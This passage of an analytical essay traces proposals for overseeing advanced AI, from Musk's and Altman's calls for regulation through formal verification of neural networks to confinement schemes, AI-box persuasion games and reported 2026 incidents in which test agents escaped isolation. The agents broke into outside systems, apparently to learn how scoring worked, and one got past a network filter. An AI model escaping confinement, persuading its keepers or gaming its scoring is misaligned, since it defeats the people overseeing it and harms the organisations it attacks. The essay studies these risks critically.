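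In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy also discussed whether anyone could detect a secret project. Several writers had argued that AGI would be far easier to hide than nuclear weapons because it needs much less infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might pick up. They were right about the investments, given how many chips it now takes to train a frontier model.

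By the time Musk and Altman began to call for regulation, researchers had published versions of most of the mechanisms that people proposed over the next few years.

### Musk asks for oversight

On 24 October 2014, Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, took questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage*, an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. In his answer, reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He then compared AI developers to a man who summons a demon and is sure he can control it.

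Musk proposed oversight but named no agency, test or rule. TechNewsWorld's *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling* pointed out that he spent only seconds on the subject in a session of more than an hour. His comparison of AI to summoning a demon got most of the attention, and it appeared in the headlines of both that article and Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks whose advisory board Musk had joined some months earlier, republished the remarks in full, including the sentence about oversight.

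Musk made a better argument to a meeting of American state governors on 15 July 2017. Vision Systems Design's *Artificial intelligence a risk to human civilization, says Elon Musk* (2017) reports that he called AI a rare case that called for proactive regulation, because "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late". He added that companies had to race to build AI or their competitors would crush them.

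Musk's point about racing is a reason for a regulator that Joy's essay had lacked. Joy relied on scientists with strong principles, but if Musk was right, a company that acted on such principles would lose its place to a less scrupulous one, and only a rule that applied to all companies could slow the race. The same reasoning works against a purely national regulator, since it might leave the race to companies in other countries.

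Musk still had no mechanism to propose for overseeing AI. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear someone suggest regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the first step would be to learn as much as possible. This was sensible but modest, given that he had just described AI as a risk to civilisation. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible".

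### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology.

The companies did not publish the names of the board's members, its powers or any decision it made. Later press accounts describe a meeting at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk as a member, but no regular programme of work after that. In 2017 DeepMind opened a separate research unit on ethics and society, with outside advisers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for more independence, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

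Outsiders had no way to know whether the secret board had vetoed anything, what access it had, or whether Google was obliged to listen to it. Such a board could in principle restrain a company, for example by vetoing a military contract without announcing it. But the founders had negotiated for the board as part of a sale, so the people with the best claim to enforce Google's promise had become Google employees.

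### Altman's list

In early 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he described superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought it might destroy people in pursuit of some other goal rather than out of malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He had planned to write only about solutions, but friends who read his drafts convinced him to explain the problem first.

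Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* called on the United States and all other governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He wanted the rules to address both deliberate misuse of machine intelligence, such as disrupting financial markets or air traffic control, and accidents in which someone develops an SMI that then acts unpredictably.

| Clause | What Altman asked for | What he left open |
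|---|---|---|
| **A new agency** | A new American body, because the government had "broken all trust" with the technology industry | Its powers, staff and budget |
| **A search for hidden projects** | A worldwide search for groups that seem to be training a significant machine intelligence or receiving help from one | What would give such a group away, and who may search in other countries |
| **Demonstrations of capability** | Companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without having to disclose how | How often, which abilities, and who chooses the tests |
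| **Air-gapped computers** | Beyond "a certain checkpoint", development happens only on computers with no connection to a network | Where the checkpoint is |
| **Human intervention** | Self-improving software needs a person to act before each new iteration | What the person should check before agreeing |
| **Code review** | Third parties review certain parts of the software | Which parts, which reviewers, and what follows if they find a fault |
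| **A first system that detects rivals** | The first SMI must do humanity no harm, must detect other SMIs without acting against them, and must otherwise have no effect on the world | How to build it, which he said nobody knew |
| **Funding** | Lots of research money for groups that comply with all of this, especially those working on safety | How much, and who decides that a group complies |

Finally, he asked for a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI, perhaps by merging with it. He thought people did not have to work this out yet.

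The demonstrations are the most practical item. A regulator could have started asking for them the next day, and companies would have given away few secrets. But a company can leave out whatever it would rather not show, and it cannot show an ability it has not discovered.

The effect of the air gap depends entirely on where the checkpoint is set. Altman came close to giving a number in a footnote about when SMI might arrive. He suggested assuming that a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and that its neurons fire about five times a second, which gives 500 trillion signals per second. He did not use this as a legal threshold, and it would have been a bad one. If each signal counts as one operation, a single high-end AI chip from the early 2020s exceeds it, so the rule would have applied to a great many ordinary computers in data centres.

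The strangest clause, about the first SMI, resembles Shulman's machine inspectors and Fredkin's idea of using one artificial intelligence to find another. But a detector is useful only if it reports what it finds, and the report could be dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's suggestion that a country might launch a nuclear first strike if it believed a rival was close to AGI. A machine that truthfully reported such a rival might therefore break the rule against causing even indirect harm.

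Altman listed no penalties. He expected the law to work largely through funding, since most venture investors and large technology companies don't want to break major laws. This is plausible for an American start-up but much less so for a foreign government's laboratory. He told people who feared that regulation would let other countries take the lead that a little regulation could hardly outweigh American companies' head start and talent.

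He was "not very optimistic" that the safeguards (the air gap, human intervention and code review) would work for anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He referred to the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. This doubt applies to more than deliberate misuse. A machine that persuades its keeper to release it is also acting unpredictably, which he had included in the accident case. The rules would therefore help mostly with ordinary bugs, but he pointed out that a bug could be disastrous and thought the attempt worthwhile.

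VentureBeat covered the post the same day and quoted several clauses at length, but it described the search for hidden projects as a system for measuring the benefit of machine intelligence. The article noted that Altman had not set a date for any of the proposals. In 2023, he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

### Personal links

Altman's post has much in common with the earlier academic proposals, though he cited none of them. The people around him knew that work well. He ended by thanking seven people for reading drafts of the two posts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the following year and later co-founded Anthropic. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Sotala worked. Muehlhauser is listed as a co-author of an early version of the survey, *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic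 AGI Risk* (Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser), and the published version credits him with extensive assistance.

The survey's acknowledgements include Miles Brundage, who later led the two papers on auditing AI companies, and Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*.

This is good evidence that Altman had access to the earlier ideas, but weaker evidence of where he got any particular one. The thanks do not show what Amodei or Muehlhauser suggested, or whether Altman accepted it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) could also explain much of the overlap. Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the topic, Musk had recommended it on Twitter two months before his remarks at MIT, and Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that it discusses many of the proposals in their survey.

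### Premature, vague or self-interested?

Many scientists thought it was too early to worry. The survey lists Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and the psychologist Steven Pinker among those who considered AGI remote. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called concern about it an "imprudent pastime" that distracted people from more immediate threats, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Altman partly agreed, as he also thought that SMI was probably decades away and that the world already had pressing problems.

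Sotala and Yampolskiy compared AGI with asteroid impacts, which people generally consider worth studying. Even a high estimate of the rate of civilisation-threatening impacts, one every 100,000 years, implies a chance of less than 0.1% in the next century. AGI within a century seemed considerably more likely to them. Experts had a poor record of predicting when it would arrive, so nobody had good reason to be confident that it was far away.

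This is a good argument for research, which is cheap. It is a much weaker argument for a new agency or a treaty, which would impose costs on an entire industry for decades before the danger arrived. The case for acting early rests more on how long governments take. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt thought that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. They added that full AGI might follow before anyone could finish negotiating a treaty. If so, regulation may never be both politically possible and in time unless someone has prepared the details beforehand.

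The proposals were easiest to criticise for their lack of detail. Altman predicted that commenters would find his "not nearly specific enough", agreed with them, and said he wanted to begin a conversation. Brown and Duguid criticised Joy more sharply, arguing that solutions such as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work looked weak beside the catastrophe he described. A rough proposal can still be useful if someone fills in the details, and Altman and Joy both asked for further work. But vagueness also protects a proposal from specific objections. Altman had not said where his checkpoint was, so nobody could object that it was too high or too low.

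The suspicion of self-interest had some basis. Musk had joined Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in investing $40 million in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain. Live Science remarked that it might seem odd for Musk to invest in AI while warning against it. Musk said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. More generally, Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that established interest groups with money at stake would lobby over any real legislation, so the legislation might not serve the public even if its original supporters were sincere.

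In May 2015, soon after writing his proposals, Altman emailed Musk to suggest that Y Combinator start a large AI project so that someone other than Google would build advanced AI first. He promised that the project would support all regulation. He and Musk co-founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later in a lawsuit between them. The clauses on code reviews and air gaps would have burdened OpenAI as much as any other laboratory, so they are hard to explain as a commercial manoeuvre. A commercial motive is easier to suspect in the funding clause, because it would have given public money to compliant groups working on safety, and OpenAI could have applied.

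## Proving that a system meets its specification

Altman wanted third parties to review the code of powerful AI systems, but he did not say what they should check it against. Formal verification needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A person or a program then looks for a proof that the model meets the specification for every allowed input, whereas tests give statistical evidence from the inputs someone tried. The proof applies to the real system only if the model matches reality.

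### A proof about one unit

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Take a tiny network with one such unit:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − x

The allowed inputs are all numbers x from 0 to 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 0.5. The quickest method is to find the range of each part and add the ranges. Here 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Since −x lies between −1 and 0, the sum, y, must lie between −1 and 1.

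That range is correct, but it does not prove that y stays at or below 0.5. The trouble is that the calculation adds the highest value of the ReLU, which occurs at x = 1, to the highest value of −x, which occurs at x = 0. No single x produces both. Splitting the inputs at x = 0.5, where the unit switches on, removes enough of this slack:

| | x from 0 to 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **2x − 1** | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
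| **ReLU(2x − 1)** | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| **−x** | −0.5 to 0 | −1 to −0.5 |
| **y** | −0.5 to 0 | −1 to 0.5 |

In both halves y is at most 0.5, so the proof is complete. (The true maximum is 0. The bound for the right half is still loose, but it is tight enough.)

One unit needed two cases. A network with n units can need up to 2ⁿ, because each unit may be on or off. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verification programs avoid most of the splits. If x could only range from 0.6 to 1, for example, the unit would always be on and would not need a split. Proofs about a small region of inputs are therefore much easier than proofs about every input a network might receive. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast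 on all of them.

### An agent that refuses to delete your files

The idea of giving AI agents formal safety constraints goes back at least to *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), whose title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

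One proposed constraint, called *dont-disturb*, protects a condition C that the user supplies, such as "this file is on tape or still exists". A plan satisfies the constraint if every instance of C that held at the start still holds after each action. The agent's planning program checks each new action's effects against every constraint before adding it to the plan. If the action would delete a document with no backup, the program must either copy the document to tape first or give up the deletion. A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires the agent to clean up after itself by the end of the plan, for instance by recompressing files it had opened. A direct order from the user overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*.

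The guarantee comes from how the planner builds a plan, so nobody has to prove each plan safe afterwards. Weld and Etzioni considered making the agent prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless, but rejected this as computationally intractable.

Weld and Etzioni's guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information, nothing else changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. It also depends on the constraint C. An agent could free disk space by emptying every document without breaking the constraint, because each file would still exist at zero bytes. Weld and Etzioni described the paper as a call to arms and did not claim to have found the right definition of harm. They ended it with a list of open questions, including how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

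### The AAAI panel

Fourteen years later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, chaired the panel with Bart Selman, and AAAI listed Etzioni as a member. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes overall skepticism among the panelists about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. One group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panelists also thought more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", but the report included no method or budget for it.

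In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency. He said many AI researchers changed their minds over the next five years, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the Stanford study of that name to the panel. The study listed loss of control as a subject to investigate.

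### Omohundro's scaffolding

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, thought loss of control was the default. He argued that a rational system with almost any goal will resist shutdown and try to acquire resources, since both help it to achieve the goal. He also thought that designing safe advanced systems would be too subtle for people to do without help from AI. Omohundro (2011), in *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, proposed to get that help in stages:

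1. People build a limited system, S₁, and prove that it runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions and improves itself only in specified ways.

2. They use S₁ to design better hardware and a second system, S₂, with fewer restrictions but stronger proofs of safety.

3. They use S₂ in the same way to design S₃, and so on.

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compared this to the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until it is complete. People would also use the early systems to model human values and to design infrastructure that detects dangerous systems. In his slides, he calls this infrastructure a "global immune system", which sounds much like the defence against nanotechnology that Joy had feared would attack the wrong things.

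The first stage is the most convincing, because a limit such as "uses no more than this much memory" is easy to state exactly. But Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, warned that theorems are only as reliable as the models behind them, and that a system with a reason to break its limits would look for places where the model is wrong. He cited researchers who had extracted a secret key from one virtual machine by running another, supposedly separate, on the same computer and watching traces in a shared memory cache. He therefore wanted designers to give a system goals that favour obeying its limits, as well as proving that it obeys them. That is sensible, but it means designers must still get the goals right, even with the proofs.

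Omohundro published the plan in a journal in 2014 as *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*. The foundations the plan needed were missing, and his *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) called the world's technological infrastructure "woefully buggy, insecure, and sloppy".

### The 2015 research priorities

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and more than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter. The paper frames three of its four categories as questions. Verification is "Did I build the system right?", validity is "Did I build the right system?", and control is whether anyone can still fix a system they built wrong. The fourth, security, means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.

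Russell and his co-authors gave the general form of a theorem about an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The agent can still be harmful when the theorem is true, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. In their example of a bad ψ, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible repeatedly tips out its dust and collects it again. They concluded that the specification itself cannot be verified, since nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

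Their discussion of self-improving systems also raises a problem for Omohundro's later stages. Suppose S₁ has to prove that whatever S₂ proves is true. If S₂ reasons from the same axioms, S₁ would in effect have to prove its own axioms trustworthy, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of sufficient strength. S₁ can still prove a simple limit on memory from S₂'s code, because that proof doesn't rely on anything S₂ concludes. The problem arises when S₁ has to show that S₂'s judgement is sound. Russell and his co-authors thought it unclear whether anyone could overcome the problem.

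The influence of earlier work is unusually well documented here. *Research Priorities* quotes the AAAI panel's sentence about verifying behaviour, describes itself as a natural continuation of such efforts, and thanks both of the panel's chairs. It also quotes Weld and Etzioni's warning that society will reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe. This shows that the earlier work helped shape an agenda, but not that it shaped the software later used to verify networks, which has its own roots in automated reasoning.

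### What researchers have managed to prove

Before 2017, verification programs designed for neural networks could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues then applied verification to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU units and gave one of five pieces of advice based on readings such as the speed and course of the two aircraft.

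Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It first lets some units break the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs aren't enough, so it can ignore many of the units. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when it is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover only the network's calculations, so they don't rule out errors caused by a faulty sensor that reports the other aircraft in the wrong place.

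Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days and others never finished. In the field's annual competition, programs now get 116 seconds for each. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The following year's contest set 3,618 problems about 553 networks, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They included these:

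| Network | Parameters | What the program had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a range of situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives a small change to the image |
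| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

A network can be included in the contest even if no program proved much about it. Proofs about the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have a few million parameters, are routine enough that the benchmark excludes images a basic method could already handle. VGG-16 is at the limit of what the field attempts, though its size is a slightly misleading guide to the difficulty because some of the questions about it concern a single pixel.

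Results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, show the difficulty better. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained a network by methods that make such proofs easier. It labelled 83.54% of test images correctly, and for 66.04% a program could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel value shifted by up to 2/255. For 6.58%, the program had no result after 1,000 seconds on each image. A wider version of the same network labelled 85.37% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.28% and the unresolved share more than doubled. Ordinary classifiers for these images are right more than 95% of the time, so making a network easier to verify also lowers its accuracy.

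The vision transformers are the most relevant to frontier AI, because leading language models are also transformers. Their designers kept these vision models to two or three layers so that the verification programs might be able to verify them. A language model with a trillion weights is more than ten million times larger than these models.

Besides the difficulty of size, someone has to express the property as a statement about numbers. The sentence classifier is an attempt to do this for language. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A separate language model converts each question and its rewordings into lists of numbers, and the proof covers the smallest box that contains them all. The proof does not cover the language model itself, and a user may find a wording that falls outside the box.

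### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro revived the older ambition in their 2023 paper "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI". In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. His colleagues included Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who had helped create Reluplex.

Both papers propose ways to avoid proving things about a trillion weights directly. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI could convert what a network had learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues called for three components: a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification. An untrusted AI could then suggest a plan for running a power station,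 and the operators would use the plan only if it came with a valid proof.

The argument for proof starts from the premise that a system much more capable than its testers could pass every test and still be dangerous. This is hard to dispute, at least for systems that can tell when people are testing them.

It then claims that people can rely on a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it took extraordinary ability, and Omohundro had pointed out that proof-checking programs are short enough for people to inspect. If the checker and the axioms are sound, even a hostile superintelligence cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. A proof is therefore one form of the checkable advice that Good's plan depended on.

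The proofs also can't require too much human labor, so in practice AI systems have to write them. This idea was speculative in 2023, but later developments have supported it.

Critics have concentrated on the remaining premise, that the theorem would be about safety in the real world. This requires a good enough world model and definition of harm. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world detailed enough to extend a proof's guarantee to it. Proving that a new virus could not make people ill, for example, would require a model of the human body far beyond current biology. Defining harm is no easier, as Weld and Etzioni found when they tried to do it for a single disk.

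The supporters propose to start with easier problems than this objection suggests. In a passage that Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes in his summary, Tegmark and Omohundro point to problems with very clear specifications, such as provable cybersecurity. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm where certainty isn't possible. And a world model does not have to be accurate if it errs on the safe side. In the small example above, the first range for y, from −1 to 1, was much too wide, but it would still have been enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.

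Electricity grids suit this approach because engineers already know the limits on voltage and on the power each line can carry. The 2026 competition included networks for running a grid, with those limits as part of the specification.

The reply is much less persuasive for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. A cautious world model would have to include everything people might do after reading the assistant's answers, and some of those things are terrible, so no useful assistant could pass verification. Developers could restrict it to a few harmless kinds of answer, but it would then no longer be a general assistant. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks achievable for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, but a long way off for the systems that worry its supporters most. Even where a proof is possible, it protects nobody if the developer runs a different version of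 the system, so inspectors would need to check which version is running.

### When AI writes the proofs

Proving that software was correct used to take so much work that few companies did it. *Research Priorities* gave seL4, a small operating-system kernel, as an example of what verification could do. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took about 20 person-years.

By 2026 AI systems could write long proofs in formal languages such as Lean. The proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so AI can make verification less expensive without anyone having to trust the AI. This makes Omohundro's first stage more feasible, because it needed verified foundations that had been too expensive to build.

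AI also writes verification programs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University spent two months producing one with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Ladner and colleagues report that it came second out of 13 in the 2026 competition. Relying on such a program takes more trust than relying on a written proof, because a bug can make the program report a proof that does not exist, and nobody may notice if no rival program finds a counterexample. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, award 10 for a right one, and include problems designed to expose such bugs. Rounding is another problem, because many of these programs use exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

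Better proof-writing may not help much with the networks themselves. It can help find a short proof where one exists, but most computer scientists believe that some true statements about such networks have no short proof.

Checking a proof does not settle what should be proved. Suppose a company asks an AI to show that a delivery drone never hits anyone, and lets it write both the theorem and the proof. If the theorem assumes a wind speed below zero, no real flight satisfies that assumption, so the theorem is true whatever the drone does and a proof checker would accept the proof. A person who read the assumptions would spot this mistake at once, but only because the example is short and simple. A definition of harm to the public could run to thousands of lines, and a similar mistake in the middle would be much harder to find.

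For now, AI-written proofs are most useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the operating system and the filter that blocks forbidden connections, because people can write and read the few pages needed to specify what those programs should do.

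## Isolated computers and human approval of each step

Proving that a filter blocks every forbidden connection helps only if the AI system runs behind that filter. Confinement was first studied as a problem in ordinary computing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from leaking information while it runs, such as a borrowed program passing on a customer's data. AI researchers later proposed confining AI systems to protect everyone outside from what the systems might do.

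Suppose a company has an AI system that designs medicines, and nobody knows whether to trust it. Full confinement would have four parts:

- The computer has no network link, so the system cannot contact other machines.

- The operators restrict its outputs, perhaps to a recipe in a fixed format with no room for a message to the chemist.

- Only a few people can use it, and none of them can release it alone.

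- A person decides before each further step, such as giving the system a new tool or using it to build its successor.

A company can adopt one of these measures without the others. For example, disconnecting a computer from the network does not stop a chemist from taking a recipe written by the AI system out of the room and making the substance.

### The leakproof singularity

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered how people could respond to the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted. He suggested creating the first human-level systems in a computer simulation, where researchers could watch them before giving them access to the real world. He called the ideal version, from which nothing escapes, a "leakproof singularity". *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of his earlier talk on the idea, lists "no red pills" among his rules, after the pill that lets people out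 of the simulated world in *The Matrix*.

Chalmers then argued that nobody could achieve this ideal. A system is useless to people unless it affects them, and even watching it lets information out. People would also keep a way to give the system more access, since many of the benefits depend on eventually doing so. A superintelligent system that could talk to its keepers would only have to persuade them to release it, perhaps by telling them how many lives it could save that month. Even without a conversation, a system that had read enough human writing could work out how to behave so that observers would release it. People would therefore have to keep information about themselves from reaching the system, but Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly escape anyway.

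"Almost certainly" seems too strong. The argument depends on two assumptions, that some message would work on any keeper and that the people who read the messages can open the exit. Operators can make the second false by giving the key to someone who never sees the output, although that person then has to rely on colleagues who do.

Chalmers still recommended isolating early systems, whose operators could remove the barriers in stages if all went well. He suggested slowing down the simulation if a system turned out badly, because switching it off might kill conscious beings.

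At the talk, Chalmers said he thought simulated evolution was the most likely route to advanced AI, and he described learning as "still hard". Evolved systems might never have seen a human sentence, but developers trained language models on a vast amount of human writing, the information Chalmers wanted to withhold. Isolating such a model can limit its actions, but doesn't remove what it has already learned about people.

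### A system that only answers questions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a less isolated design in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their "Oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this design poses considerable difficulties. According to a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, people could fall for an oracle's manipulation or become dependent on it. The paper argues that an oracle is still safer than a general AI and that its operators can add further precautions.

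Dependence is easy to overlook because it requires no deception. If a hospital relies on an oracle for every diagnosis, its doctors may eventually be unable to tell when to reject an answer, even though they still have the authority to reject it.

Yampolskiy addressed Chalmers's problem with a much stricter protocol in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012). People would ask only questions that had two equally likely answers and that they could also answer themselves. Experts would review each question for safety, and the system would reply with a single bit, yes or no.

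Limiting each answer to one bit, such as yes or no, protects well against hidden messages. A thousand answers contain 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Smuggling out a one-megabyte program would take eight million answers, and someone outside would have to put them together. But the system could still give a wrong answer. If engineers ask whether a bridge design will survive a storm and check every reply themselves, the system saves them little work. If they check one reply in a hundred, a single false answer has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

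The main dilemma of confinement is that a system that gives useful answers is no longer fully isolated. For example, twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one medicine among about a million candidates (2²⁰). This would be very useful, but it would also let the system choose a chemical that people will swallow. Operators can restrict outputs further, but each restriction removes some of the benefit.

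The computer may also have communication channels that its operators haven't noticed. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes only that his protocol will give researchers "a little more time".

### Talking the gatekeeper round

*AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, splits the problem into whether people can prevent the AI from interacting with the world and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, tried to settle an argument about the second question by offering to play the machine. His opponents had said they could always refuse to release it, whatever it told them.

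Yudkowsky, playing the AI, typed to a volunteer "gatekeeper" for at least two hours and would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper did not release him. He played Nathan Russell that March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. Nobody else knows how he did it, because the players agreed to keep their conversations secret. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short online history, lists five games in all, of which the AI player won three.

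A single release is enough to refute the claim that anyone who is sure of refusing will refuse, at least in a game. But the games provide almost no evidence of how often persuasion would work. Even if the five gatekeepers were a random sample, three releases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because Yudkowsky chose to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine giving in.

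The rules Yudkowsky later wrote down also favour the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, cannot consult anyone, and must accept the AI player's account of any test result. Without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether he found an argument that would work on a real guard or one that works only in a game, such as the argument that letting the AI out would make people take the danger seriously. He describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games could also understate the danger, since a human player may be much less persuasive than a superhuman machine.

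A later game is more informative because one of the players described it. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player recounts losing to a gatekeeper who kept stalling by checking with someone else or objecting that a proposed test was illegal. This suggests that committees and delays are useful, and a real company could have both. The gatekeeper won under the rules, but the AI was barely contained by the end, because the gatekeeper had granted access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones.

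### Containment failures in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were selling models that could browse the web and run programs for hours. Developers still relied on isolation when they trained and tested models, and that isolation failed several times.

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Researchers had imagined something similar in a 2016 thought experiment, in which a program that plays *Super Mario* for points breaks out of the game into the console, and then into the host computer, because each escape raises its score.

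Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These look like ordinary security failures, closer to Lampson's problem than to Yudkowsky's. That is mildly encouraging, because engineers know how to correct a wrong setting, while nobody knows how to make a person impossible to persuade. However, the models got out even though they were far from the superintelligence that Chalmers had in mind. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, which was too late for anyone to approve or reject their steps.

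Both companies then paused some of their work. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. It also paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

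On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, an agent in training got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot, so the August safeguards were evidently not enough. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

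People did intervene in these cases, at considerable cost to their employers. But they intervened after the failures, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume.

### Who approves the next improvement?

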